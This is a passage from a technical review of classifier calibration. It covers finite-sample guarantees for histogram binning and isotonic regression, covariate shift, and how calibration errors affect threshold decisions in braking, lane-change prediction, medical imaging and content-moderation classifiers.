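A user can still obtain a guarantee by binning GPcalib's output. The user fits GPcalib on one part of the calibration data and uses another part to estimate the share of positives in each bin of corrected probabilities. The binning guarantee holds for any score, including GPcalib's. With many classes, the same procedure works for top-label calibration if the score is the corrected confidence and the label records whether the predicted class is correct.

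### How many examples binning needs

Histogram binning replaces each score with the share of positive calibration examples in its bin. Write s_b for this share in bin b, N_b for the number of calibration examples in the bin, and B for the number of bins. If the bins are fixed in advance, the true share differs from s_b by at most

√( 2 s_b(1 − s_b) ln(3B/α) / N_b ) + 3 ln(3B/α) / N_b

in all bins at once, with probability at least 1 − α. Gupta and colleagues derive this from an inequality that uses the observed variance of the labels. A simpler inequality by Wassily Hoeffding ignores the variance and gives

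√( ln(2B/α) / (2N_b) ).

For ten bins and α = 0.1, the two formulas give these limits on the error:

| Calibration examples per bin | Variance-based, share 0.8 | Variance-based, share 0.99 | Hoeffding, any share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.060 | 0.028 | 0.051 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.016 |

The variance-based formula is better when the share is close to 0 or 1 and the bin holds enough examples. This is useful for accurate classifiers, whose predictions mostly fall in such bins.

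Most of the experiments by Wenger and colleagues used 1,000 calibration examples. If these are divided equally among ten bins, each bin holds 100. Even the better formula then guarantees only that every output is within 0.16 of the true share. The usual error is much smaller, since the standard error for a share of 0.8 is 0.04. The guaranteed limit is wider because it has to hold in all ten bins at once and for every distribution.

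The bin with the fewest examples usually determines the guarantee for the whole map. Equal-width bins can be nearly empty, so Gupta and colleagues recommend equal-count bins. Their proof splits the calibration set, using the first part to place the bin edges and the second to estimate the shares. The first part need not grow with the calibration set. With 10,000 examples in the second part, ten bins and α = 0.1, their theorem guarantees at least 337 examples in every bin, compared with an average of 1,000. With 1,000 examples in the second part, the bound is negative, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

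In 2021, Gupta and Ramdas proved guarantees for histogram binning without this split, using the same examples to set the bin edges and to estimate the share of positives in each bin. This works because equal-count edges depend only on the scores. Once the edges are known, the examples between two of them are still independent draws from that range, so their labels estimate the bin's share without bias. All 1,000 examples can therefore be used to estimate the shares, and each of the ten bins is certain to hold about 100.

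A user may also want to keep collecting examples until the limits are narrow enough. The formulas above are not valid in this case, because the user could stop when chance has made the estimates look good. Gupta and colleagues give a wider limit that holds at all sample sizes at once. For a bin with 1,000 examples and a share of 0.8, this limit is about 0.15 instead of 0.06. The two limits shrink at nearly the same rate as data accumulate.

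### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression also outputs the average label of each block of examples, but the labels determine where the blocks begin and end, so the bounds for fixed bins do not apply. The fitted map is exactly calibrated on its own calibration set, but whether its error on new data always approaches zero was an open question for some time.

*An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (Rossellini, Barber and colleagues, 2026) counts the blocks, the groups of examples to which isotonic regression gives the same output. With labels of 0 and 1, the average of a block is a fraction whose denominator is at most the block's size. Blocks of one example can only output 0 or 1, blocks of two add 1/2, and blocks of three add 1/3 and 2/3. Different blocks must have different averages, so a map with many blocks must have some large ones. With 18 examples, the map can have at most seven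 distinct outputs: 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1.

The largest possible number of blocks for n examples is about 0.88 · n^(2/3). With 1,000 examples this is 89 blocks, whereas a bound from 2023 allowed 300. The limit holds for any sequence of labels, without any assumptions about probability.

To get from the number of blocks to the calibration error, Rossellini and colleagues assume that the calibration examples and the new case are independent draws from the same distribution, with a single number as the score. The average gap then has an upper bound of order √(k · ln n / n), where k is the number of blocks. Inserting the largest possible k gives

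ECE of order n^(−1/6) · √(ln n),

with high probability. As far as Rossellini and colleagues know, this is the first useful distribution-free bound on the ECE of isotonic regression. It holds even if the classifier ranks cases incorrectly.

The bound shrinks very slowly. If we ignore the logarithm, halving the bound takes 64 times as many examples. With the constants in the proof and a 10% chance that the bound fails, the worst-case bound drops below 1 only with more than a billion calibration examples. The theorem therefore shows that the error eventually disappears, but it doesn't usefully limit the error at realistic sample sizes.

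Rossellini and colleagues believe the bound is loose for independent data. In their simulations, the typical number of blocks appears to grow only as n^(1/3), or about ten for 1,000 examples if the constant is 1. Using this number in the same formula would improve the rate to about n^(−1/3). Earlier work had already proved a rate of n^(−1/3) assuming that the true frequency has bounded variation, meaning that its rises and falls along the scale of scores have a finite sum.

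The bound also limits only the average gap. It can hold even when isotonic regression outputs 1 after two positive examples, because a block that covers few new cases contributes little to the ECE. Fixed or equal-count bins are better for a user who needs a limit on the gap at every output.

### Images with dependent pixels

All these bounds assume that examples are independent. This assumption fails in image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. Neighbouring pixels usually have the same label, so a million pixels from 50 images contain much less information than a million independent examples.

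Viti and Holler (2026), in *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation*, adapt histogram binning to label each pixel of an image as positive or negative. They place equal-count bins using one set of images and estimate the share of positive pixels in each bin from another. Their error bound depends on how strongly each pixel's label influences the labels of the others. R denotes a pixel's total influence, including its influence on itself, and equals 1 when pixels are independent. If R is the same for all N pixels in a bin and the error is small, the bound behaves approximately as if the bin held N/R² independent examples. With R = 20, a bin of 500,000 pixels would count as about 1,250 examples. If R stays the same as more images are added, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

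The guarantee needs two further assumptions. First, once a pixel's own bin is known, the bins of other pixels must give no more information about its label. Second, the relation between corrected probability and true frequency must be the same everywhere in the image. Viti and Holler acknowledge that the first assumption may be too strong in some settings.

The strength of the influence is also unknown. Viti and Holler estimate it by training a small network to predict each pixel's label from earlier ones, then fitting a curve that decreases with distance. Their guarantee is approximate because an error in this estimate would make the bound wrong.

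On nine data sets, including medical scans, street scenes and photographs of pets, the measured errors of the binned maps were consistent with the estimated bound, while a bound that treated the pixels as independent was too low. In the stricter of two tests, which requires a small error in every bin at once, binning was the only method with errors below 0.1 in more than 90% of cases. When errors were counted over all pixels instead, isotonic regression, beta calibration and Platt scaling did about as well as binning on most data sets. Binning is designed to control the error in every bin at once, so its lead in the stricter test is not surprising.

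### A bound that covers Gaussian-process maps

Fujisawa and Futami derive a different bound that also covers continuous maps, many classes and Gaussian-process methods. They use PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds how much worse a fitted model can perform on new data. Their bound applies to the average result over a distribution of maps, such as the approximate posterior in GPcalib.

The bounded quantity is the difference between the binned ECE on the calibration set and its expected value on a new test set of the same size n. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average difference is at most

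( KL + B ln 2 + ln(1/δ) + 4λ²/n ) / λ,

where KL measures how far the posterior is from the prior, B is the number of bins in the ECE, and λ is a positive number chosen in advance. With the best λ, this equals

4 · √( (KL + B ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

This bound guarantees little when the calibration set is small. With 1,000 examples, ten bins and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.38 even if KL is zero. If KL is 18, the penalty for the zigzag in an earlier example, the bound rises to 0.66. With 100,000 examples and the same KL, it is 0.066.

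The bound also does not limit the true calibration error. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel inside the bins, so the binned ECE can be small on both sets even when the true error is large. To limit this effect, Fujisawa and Futami again assume Lipschitz continuity, this time for the accuracy of the recalibrated model. The binned ECE on the calibration set can then approach the true calibration error at the same slow rate as in their analysis without recalibration.

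The result is compatible with the impossibility theorem because the Lipschitz condition excludes the irregular distributions used in the theorem's proof. But nobody can verify the condition from a finite data set, and the Lipschitz constant is usually unknown.

The bound does not quite cover GPcalib as Wenger and colleagues fitted it, either. The prior may depend on the training set but not on the calibration set, and GPcalib fits the prior's kernel parameters to the calibration labels. Choosing these parameters in advance would satisfy the condition but make the prior less adaptable.

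The corresponding result for full calibration is much worse. Fujisawa and Futami show that, with K classes, n examples and bins for whole probability vectors, the error of the estimate is of order n^(−1/(K+2)), apart from a logarithm and a factor that depends on K. With ten classes, halving the error would take 4,096 times as many examples.

### The cost of discrete output

A guarantee is easiest to obtain when the map provides the least information. The following table applies Hoeffding's formula to 10,000 calibration examples in equally full bins, again with α = 0.1. The last column shows how much binning adds to the refinement error, measured by the Brier score, if the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the true frequency rises in a straight line from 0 to 1:

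| Bins | Guaranteed limit on the error | Added refinement error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.051 | 0.0008 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.000008 |

The methods with the strongest guarantees are not the ones that usually give the best probabilities. A single bin has the tightest guarantee but is useless, because it gives every case the same probability. Ten bins lose very little refinement in this example, but the loss can be larger for real classifiers, whose scores are less evenly spread. In the benchmark by Berta and colleagues, binned maps made the predictions of older tabular models worse.

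A method can return an interval instead of a single corrected probability. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel extend the idea of Venn-Abers predictors from yes-or-no labels to numerical outcomes such as insurance claims. Each of their intervals has a chosen probability, such as 90%, of containing the output of some calibrated map. This holds for calibration sets of any size if the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The intervals depend on a binning of the data, either fixed in advance or produced by isotonic regression. Under additional assumptions, the intervals based on isotonic regression become arbitrarily narrow as the calibration set grows.

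### When new data differ from the calibration set

Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable, but a calibration set from last year and new cases from this year may not be. If they aren't, even a map that was perfectly calibrated last year can be miscalibrated for the new cases.

Suppose a bin contains equal numbers of daytime and night-time images, and that 95% of the daytime images and 65% of the night-time ones are positive. The correct output for the bin is 0.80. If night-time images later make up 80% of the bin, the correct output is 0.71, even though nothing has changed within either group. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not.

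Gupta and colleagues correct for it by weighting the calibration examples. The weight w(x) is the density of input x in the new data divided by its density in the calibration data. In the example, night-time images get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and daytime images a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted share of positives is

(0.4 × 0.95 + 1.6 × 0.65) / (0.4 + 1.6) = 0.71,

as it should be.

If the weights are known and lie between two positive numbers L and U, binning keeps its distribution-free guarantee. For a large enough calibration set, the limit on the error is proportional to

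(U/L)² · √( B ln(6B/α) / n ).

In the example, U/L is 4, so the bound is 16 times as large as it would be without a shift. Compensating for that would take 256 times as many calibration examples. The actual loss of precision may be much smaller, because the bound covers every shift with weights in this range.

In practice, the weights are usually unknown, but one can estimate them by comparing unlabelled inputs from the old and new data. Gupta and colleagues prove that binning remains asymptotically calibrated if the estimated weights converge to the true ones for all inputs. This result gives no convergence rate, and it is no longer assumption-free, because no method can estimate arbitrary weights reliably.

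Weighting also cannot correct a change in the probability of the label. If a new camera makes night-time images harder to classify, so that the share of positives among those in the bin falls from 65% to 50%, the old labels contain no information about the change. Recalibrating the classifier then requires new labelled examples.

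## Why miscalibration matters for safety decisions

A wrong probability does harm when it changes a decision. Whether it does depends on the size of the error and the consequences of each option.

### The cost threshold

Suppose a system must either act on a possible event or do nothing. Acting when the event does not happen is a false alarm and costs a. Doing nothing when it does happen is a miss and costs b. If the true probability is q, acting has an expected cost of (1 − q)a and doing nothing has an expected cost of qb. Acting is therefore cheaper when

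q > a / (a + b).

When both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which is also the cut-off a two-class classifier uses when it picks the more probable class. In safety decisions, the errors are rarely equally bad. If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.001, so the car should brake even when the road is almost certainly clear.

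Suppose the classifier reports 0.0005 in situations where the true frequency is 0.005. The car does not brake, and the expected loss is 5, whereas braking would have meant a loss of about 1. The gap between the reported and the true probability is only 0.0045. If such situations make up 1% of all driving, they add 0.000045 to the average calibration gap, far too little for any ordinary test to detect. Reporting 0.9 where the true frequency is 0.7 is an error more than 40 times as large, but it adds no expected loss because the car brakes either way.

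Write t for the threshold. An error matters only if the reported probability p and the true probability q lie on opposite sides of t, and the extra expected cost is then

(a + b) · |q − t|.

Because t lies between p and q, this is never more than (a + b) · |q − p|. The average extra loss is therefore at most a + b times the average calibration gap for the event. With a = b = 1, a gap of 0.01 limits the extra loss to 0.02 per decision. With the values from the braking example, the same gap allows an extra loss of up to 10, while a car that braked every time would lose at most 1. The average gap would have to be below 0.001 to bring the limit under 1, and sampling noise in a typical ECE estimate is about ten times that.

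### Error measures tied to decisions

Several newer measures replace the average gap with the loss that comes from relying on the forecasts. Calibration Decision Loss, which Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu introduced in 2024, is the most that any decision-maker could lose on average by taking the forecasts at face value instead of using the true frequency behind each one. U-Calibration, from 2023, is similar but compares the forecasts with the best constant forecast.

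Both measures need a limit on the stakes, because otherwise one decision with enormous costs would always produce the largest loss. For a choice between acting and doing nothing, the usual limit amounts to a + b ≤ 2. The inequality above then gives a loss of at most twice the calibration gap. Hu and Wu proved the same bound for decisions with any number of actions.

These measures compare a forecaster with a corrected version of itself. A developer more often has to choose between two forecasters that are both miscalibrated. For this purpose Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, define the informativeness gap, the largest advantage that one forecaster has over another in any decision within the limit. They prove that it is enough to check decisions with a single threshold. Their estimate simplifies to a curve for each forecaster,

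A(t) = (1/n) · Σ (t − yᵢ), summed over all cases with pᵢ ≤ t,

where yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. With costs a = t and b = 1 − t, the term t − yᵢ is what the decision-maker saves by doing nothing in case i instead of acting. The gap is twice the largest vertical distance by which one curve exceeds the other.

A miscalibrated forecaster can be more useful for decisions than a perfectly calibrated one. In one example, it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always says 50%, which is perfectly calibrated. The other says 0% or 100% on 99% of days and is always right on those. On the remaining days it says 49% when the true frequency is 51%, or 51% when the true frequency is 49%. The second forecaster is still at least as good for every possible decision.

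One forecaster can be better at some decision thresholds and worse at others. Feng and colleagues asked four language models for probabilities of rain and of changes in the Bitcoin price. On one rain question, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had the better Brier score (0.232 against 0.252), while Qwen-Plus had the slightly better ECE (0.358 against 0.365). Gemini's largest advantage was 0.215, at a threshold of 0.65, and Qwen's was 0.082, at a threshold of 0.23. Someone who carries an umbrella once the chance of rain reaches 20% might therefore reasonably prefer Qwen-Plus, despite its worse Brier score.

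More surprisingly, recalibration can make decisions worse. Feng and colleagues applied six common recalibration maps to the four models' forecasts of ten kinds of event and measured how much a decision-maker could lose by switching from the original forecasts to the corrected ones. The largest possible loss exceeded 0.05 in nearly half of the cases with temperature scaling and in roughly 30% with histogram binning. The least harmful method first fitted a smooth curve and then binned its output.

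Such losses can arise because a map that improves the average may move some forecasts to the wrong side of a threshold. A temperature of 2 turns a correct 60% into 55%, which wrongly puts it below a threshold of 57%. The result counts only the worst threshold in each case, and the same map may have helped at others, so it does not mean that recalibration hurt most decisions. It also comes from only 40 combinations of model and event. Feng and colleagues reduced the damage by adding the informativeness gap to the log loss as a penalty. The benefit was clearest for temperature scaling, and they did not test GPcalib.

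Even these measures can miss the braking error. When the costs add up to 2 and the threshold is 0.001, predicting 0.0005 instead of the true 0.005 adds a cost of only 0.008 per affected situation, and a search over all thresholds will usually find a larger cost near the middle of the scale. A developer who knows the costs should compute the average cost at the threshold the system will use.

### Choosing which examples to label

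Requesting a label is also a decision with a threshold. In the active-learning trial by Wenger and colleagues, the Mondrian forest calibrated with GPcalib needed about 10% fewer labels than the uncalibrated one. Each forest requested a label whenever the entropy of its prediction,

−(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K),

exceeded 0.25. Entropy is 0 for a certain prediction and grows as the probability spreads over more classes. With natural logarithms, a prediction of 0.9 for one class and 0.1 for another has an entropy of 0.33, so the forest asks for a label. A prediction of 0.99 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.06, so it does not. If the forest is right 99% of the time when it says 0.9, it keeps paying for labels that teach it very little.

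Both forests started with 500 training examples, and the 10% reduction in requests is an average over ten random orderings of the data. Wenger and colleagues attribute it to lower underconfidence, which is plausible. But the trial used one data set, one kind of classifier and one entropy threshold. Raising the threshold for the uncalibrated forest would also have reduced its requests, perhaps with no loss of accuracy, but the trial did not test this or temperature scaling. The calibration examples were predictions with high entropy, so they provided little information about confident ones. The 10% reduction is a reason to run a larger experiment, but the trial did not directly measure safety on the road.

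### Lane changes

A self-driving car has to anticipate when a vehicle in the next lane will cut in. Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, estimate this from drone recordings of German motorways. Their method updates the probabilities of a left change, a right change and no change 25 times a second, usually for the next four seconds. A planning system could use these probabilities to decide how cautiously to drive. They built one version on gradient boosting and another on a mixture of normal distributions, and measured the ECE of the probability of any lane change:

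| Version | No correction | Isotonic regression | Beta calibration | Venn-Abers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.056 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.034 |
| Normal mixture | 0.093 | 0.036 | 0.054 | 0.041 |

Accuracy barely changed. It rose slightly for gradient boosting and fell by at most 0.6 percentage points for the mixture.

The uncorrected error averaged 0.056 but was larger in the range between 0.2 and 0.4, where vehicles changed lanes much more often than the gradient-boosting version predicted. A cautious planner might well set its threshold in this range, where underestimating the chance of a lane change is dangerous. However, the evaluation used only about 480 cases, so few fall in any one part of the scale. Chance alone could produce an ECE of roughly 0.02 in a sample of this size, so isotonic regression may have removed nearly all of the measurable error, and the ranking of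 the three maps is uncertain.

Calibration also matters less for one use that Kılınç and colleagues examine. To compare how early each method detects a lane change, they set the alarm threshold so that at most 5% of the vehicles that stay in their lane trigger the alarm. Applying a strictly increasing map to the alarm score would move the threshold along with the scores, so the same vehicles would trigger the alarm. Calibrated probabilities are necessary when the planner weighs the consequences of braking against those of a collision.

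### Medical images

In medical imaging, a probability can decide whether a pathologist looks at a tissue sample again or whether a pixel counts as part of a tumour. On the PCam images of lymph-node tissue, an example of the first use, isotonic regression reduced the overconfident one-layer network's errors from 41 to 35 per 100 images. This network is too weak to show how badly a clinical system would be calibrated. The cut-off of 0.5 is also wrong if missing a metastasis does more harm than checking a healthy sample.

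Viti and Holler report that, when a model outlines structures pixel by pixel, their binned map can give tight guarantees with as few as 50 calibration images, because each image contributes thousands of pixels. In their illustration, the pixels in one bin have an average confidence of 0.8 but only 70% are positive, so the map assigns them all 0.7. If a surgeon's plan included every pixel above 0.75, this correction would remove the whole bin.

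The stricter standard, which limits the error in every bin at once, is the right kind of guarantee for a threshold decision, because the average error over all pixels could be small even when the error in the one bin that matters is large. Whether the limit is tight enough depends on the threshold. An error limit of 0.1 is informative for a threshold of 0.5 but useless for a threshold of 0.01, because the allowed error is ten times the threshold itself.

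### Screening for harmful content

Operators of language models use classifiers to screen what users ask and what the model answers. A high probability of harm blocks the text or sends it to a reviewer. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, put about 1,400 items from seven existing benchmarks to several language models and asked each model whether to flag the item. Half of the items were harmful. The five models in the main ranking are small and no longer recent:

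| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 |

All the models were overconfident. Fitting one temperature per model cut the ECE to between about a third and a sixth of its original value. It changed none of the decisions, so a model that leaned towards "harmless" before still does.

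OLMo has the lowest ECE in the table but misses more than half of the harmful items. If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 10, the average loss per item on this balanced set is 2.75 for OLMo and 0.81 for Llama, although Llama has by far the highest ECE. If only 1% of items were harmful, the order would reverse, with 0.15 for OLMo and 0.85 for Llama. In either case, an operator could not have known from the ECE alone which model to use.

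Both models could do better with a cut-off that fits the costs, 1/11 (about 0.09), instead of 0.5. That cut-off makes sense only if the probabilities are calibrated, so a fitted temperature could help even though it changes no decision at 0.5. OpenAI's interface for gpt-5.4-mini, which Hu tested for reference, does not provide the probabilities of the two answers, so users can only recalibrate the confidence stated in the model's output text. For the models that provide both answer probabilities and stated confidence, the stated confidence was better calibrated but coarser.

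Hu also reports the ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. For Llama it is 0.030 on the harmful ones and 0.730 on the harmless ones. The second figure mostly reflects the fact that Llama flags 85% of harmless items. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show errors when each label is scored separately. If it gives a 0.7 probability of harm to a group of items of which 70% are harmful, that probability is too low by 0.3 for the harmful ones and too high by 0.7 for the rest. Nobody knows the true label at the time of the decision, so calibration cannot be expected to hold within each label.

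### Changed conditions

Most of these improvements were measured on test cases that resemble the calibration cases. Hu fitted each temperature on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half. *Safety-Flag* also includes four guard models, which are language models trained specifically for moderation. They raised fewer false alarms and were better calibrated than the general models, but several missed more harmful content outside the categories their documentation covers.

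An earlier paper, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), tested whether a correction fitted on one data set carries over to others. The temperatures were fitted only on XSTest, a benchmark with many harmless prompts that sound dangerous. When applied to all the other data sets, they still reduced the ECE, more so for judging a model's responses than for judging users' prompts. For prompts, a method that corrects a model's general leaning towards one answer worked better on most guard models. These results are encouraging for moderate changes in content, but the data sets are all research benchmarks and don't show what happens as users adapt to a filter over months.

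The lane-change results are similarly limited, because all the recordings come from motorways in daylight and sunshine. Kılınç and colleagues also simulated sensor failures. When severe failures also hid the vehicle's own movement, one version's accuracy dropped to roughly 65% unless it had several seconds of earlier observations. But the accuracies in the calibration comparison match those for complete data, so the low ECEs apparently do not cover such failures.

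A change in how common the event is can be corrected by arithmetic. If the scores within each class keep the same distribution, then

new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds).

Suppose a moderation classifier is calibrated on equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. A 90% probability that an item is harmful then means odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of real traffic is harmful, the base odds fall from 1:1 to 1:99, and the correct probability for that item is about 8%. The lane-change evaluation has the same problem, because two thirds of its cases are lane changes. On a real motorway most vehicles stay in their lane most of the time, so the predicted probabilities of a lane change would be far too high without a correction.

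This correction subtracts a constant, here 4.6, from the log-odds. Platt scaling and beta calibration can do that, but temperature scaling cannot. With two classes and probabilities as inputs, GPcalib cannot do it either, because it leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged.

### Subgroups and rare events

Calibration over all cases can also hide errors in groups that a system could tell apart. Suppose the braking classifier outputs 0.0009 for a certain kind of scene both by day and by night, and the two are equally common. The true frequency is 0.0001 by day and 0.0017 by night. These average to 0.0009, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated, but the car never brakes because its output is below the threshold. At night, the expected loss is 1.7 per scene, compared with 1 if the car braked.

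A calibration map that uses only the classifier's scores, whether a single temperature or a Gaussian process, cannot correct errors that differ between day and night, because it corrects equal scores in the same way. The developer has to fit separate maps or add the time of day as an input. Separate maps split the calibration set, so the correction is less reliable for the smaller group. The same problem arises with groups of people, and the developer may not know which group a person belongs to.

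For rare events, even an undivided calibration set is usually too small. If 1,000 cases with similar scores contain no events, the true frequency could still be as high as 0.003 at 95% confidence, three times the braking threshold. Lowering this upper limit to 0.001 takes about 3,000 such cases with no events. The calibration sets in the 2020 experiments had only 1,000 examples for the entire range of scores.

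The choice of calibration map then matters a lot. Isotonic regression returns 0 for every score below the lowest score of any positive example, so the car would never brake in those situations. GPcalib would stay close to the reported 0.0005 because it lacks data. Even with enough data, a version of GPcalib that takes probabilities as inputs could hardly raise 0.0005 to 0.005 while leaving a correct 0.00005 unchanged.

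One option is to collect extra examples of the rare event, for instance from targeted recordings, fit the calibration map on the enriched set, and then convert the odds back with the formula above. This works only if the extra examples resemble the events the system will encounter on the road.

### Fresh data, monitoring and handing over

The obvious response to changed conditions is to recalibrate on new data. This rarely takes too much computing time. In the lane-change experiments, isotonic regression and beta calibration took negligible time, and the slower Venn-Abers method took about 1 millisecond per frame, with a new frame every 40 milliseconds. Labels are harder to get. Lane-change predictions can be labeled automatically by checking four seconds later whether the vehicle changed lanes, but a moderation system needs a person to judge each item, and a medical system may need a biopsy.

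In their 2020 paper, Wenger and colleagues suggest two extensions for future work that would help here. One would update GPcalib continuously as labels arrive. The other, which they call active calibration, would use the uncertainty of the latent function to decide whether the next label should go to training or calibration.

Monitoring can show when recalibration is due, because correct probabilities add up to the expected number of events. For 10,000 situations with a reported probability of 0.0005, the expected number is 5, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. If the true frequency is 0.005, about 50 events occur, far more than chance would explain. Each known group should be checked separately, since errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total.

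However, the system's own actions can hide the outcomes. If a car brakes, nobody learns whether it would otherwise have collided, and reviewers who see only flagged items never see the harmful ones the system missed. An operator therefore also has to send reviewers a random sample of unflagged items, and that sample has to be large if harmful items are rare.

The remaining option is to hand uncertain cases to a person. If a review costs c and always gives the right answer, it is the cheapest choice when

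c/b < q < 1 − c/a.

Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a miss 10 and a review 0.4. The system should then send every item with a probability of harm between 0.04 and 0.6 to review. An overconfident classifier can keep such items out of review. If it reports 0.02 when the true probability is 0.1, the system lets the item through, and the expected loss is 1 instead of 0.4.

If reviewers instead take a fixed share of the items, such as the least confident half, only the order of the confidences matters, so recalibrating with a temperature changes nothing. Hu measured how well confidence ranks the items by averaging the error rate of the automated items over all possible shares. This average was 8% for Gemma, compared with an error rate of 17% on all items, and 25% for OLMo, compared with 32%. OLMo had the lowest ECE in the ranking but benefited least from review relative to its overall error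 rate, because many of its mistakes were among its most confident answers.

A braking system has no time to consult a person, but it can take a milder precaution, such as slowing down until the situation is clearer. If slowing down carries a loss of 0.1 and reliably leaves enough time to react, the same formula gives a probability threshold of 0.0001 for slowing down. The precaution makes each mistake less harmful, but it depends on probabilities ten times smaller than the original threshold, where calibration data are even scarcer.
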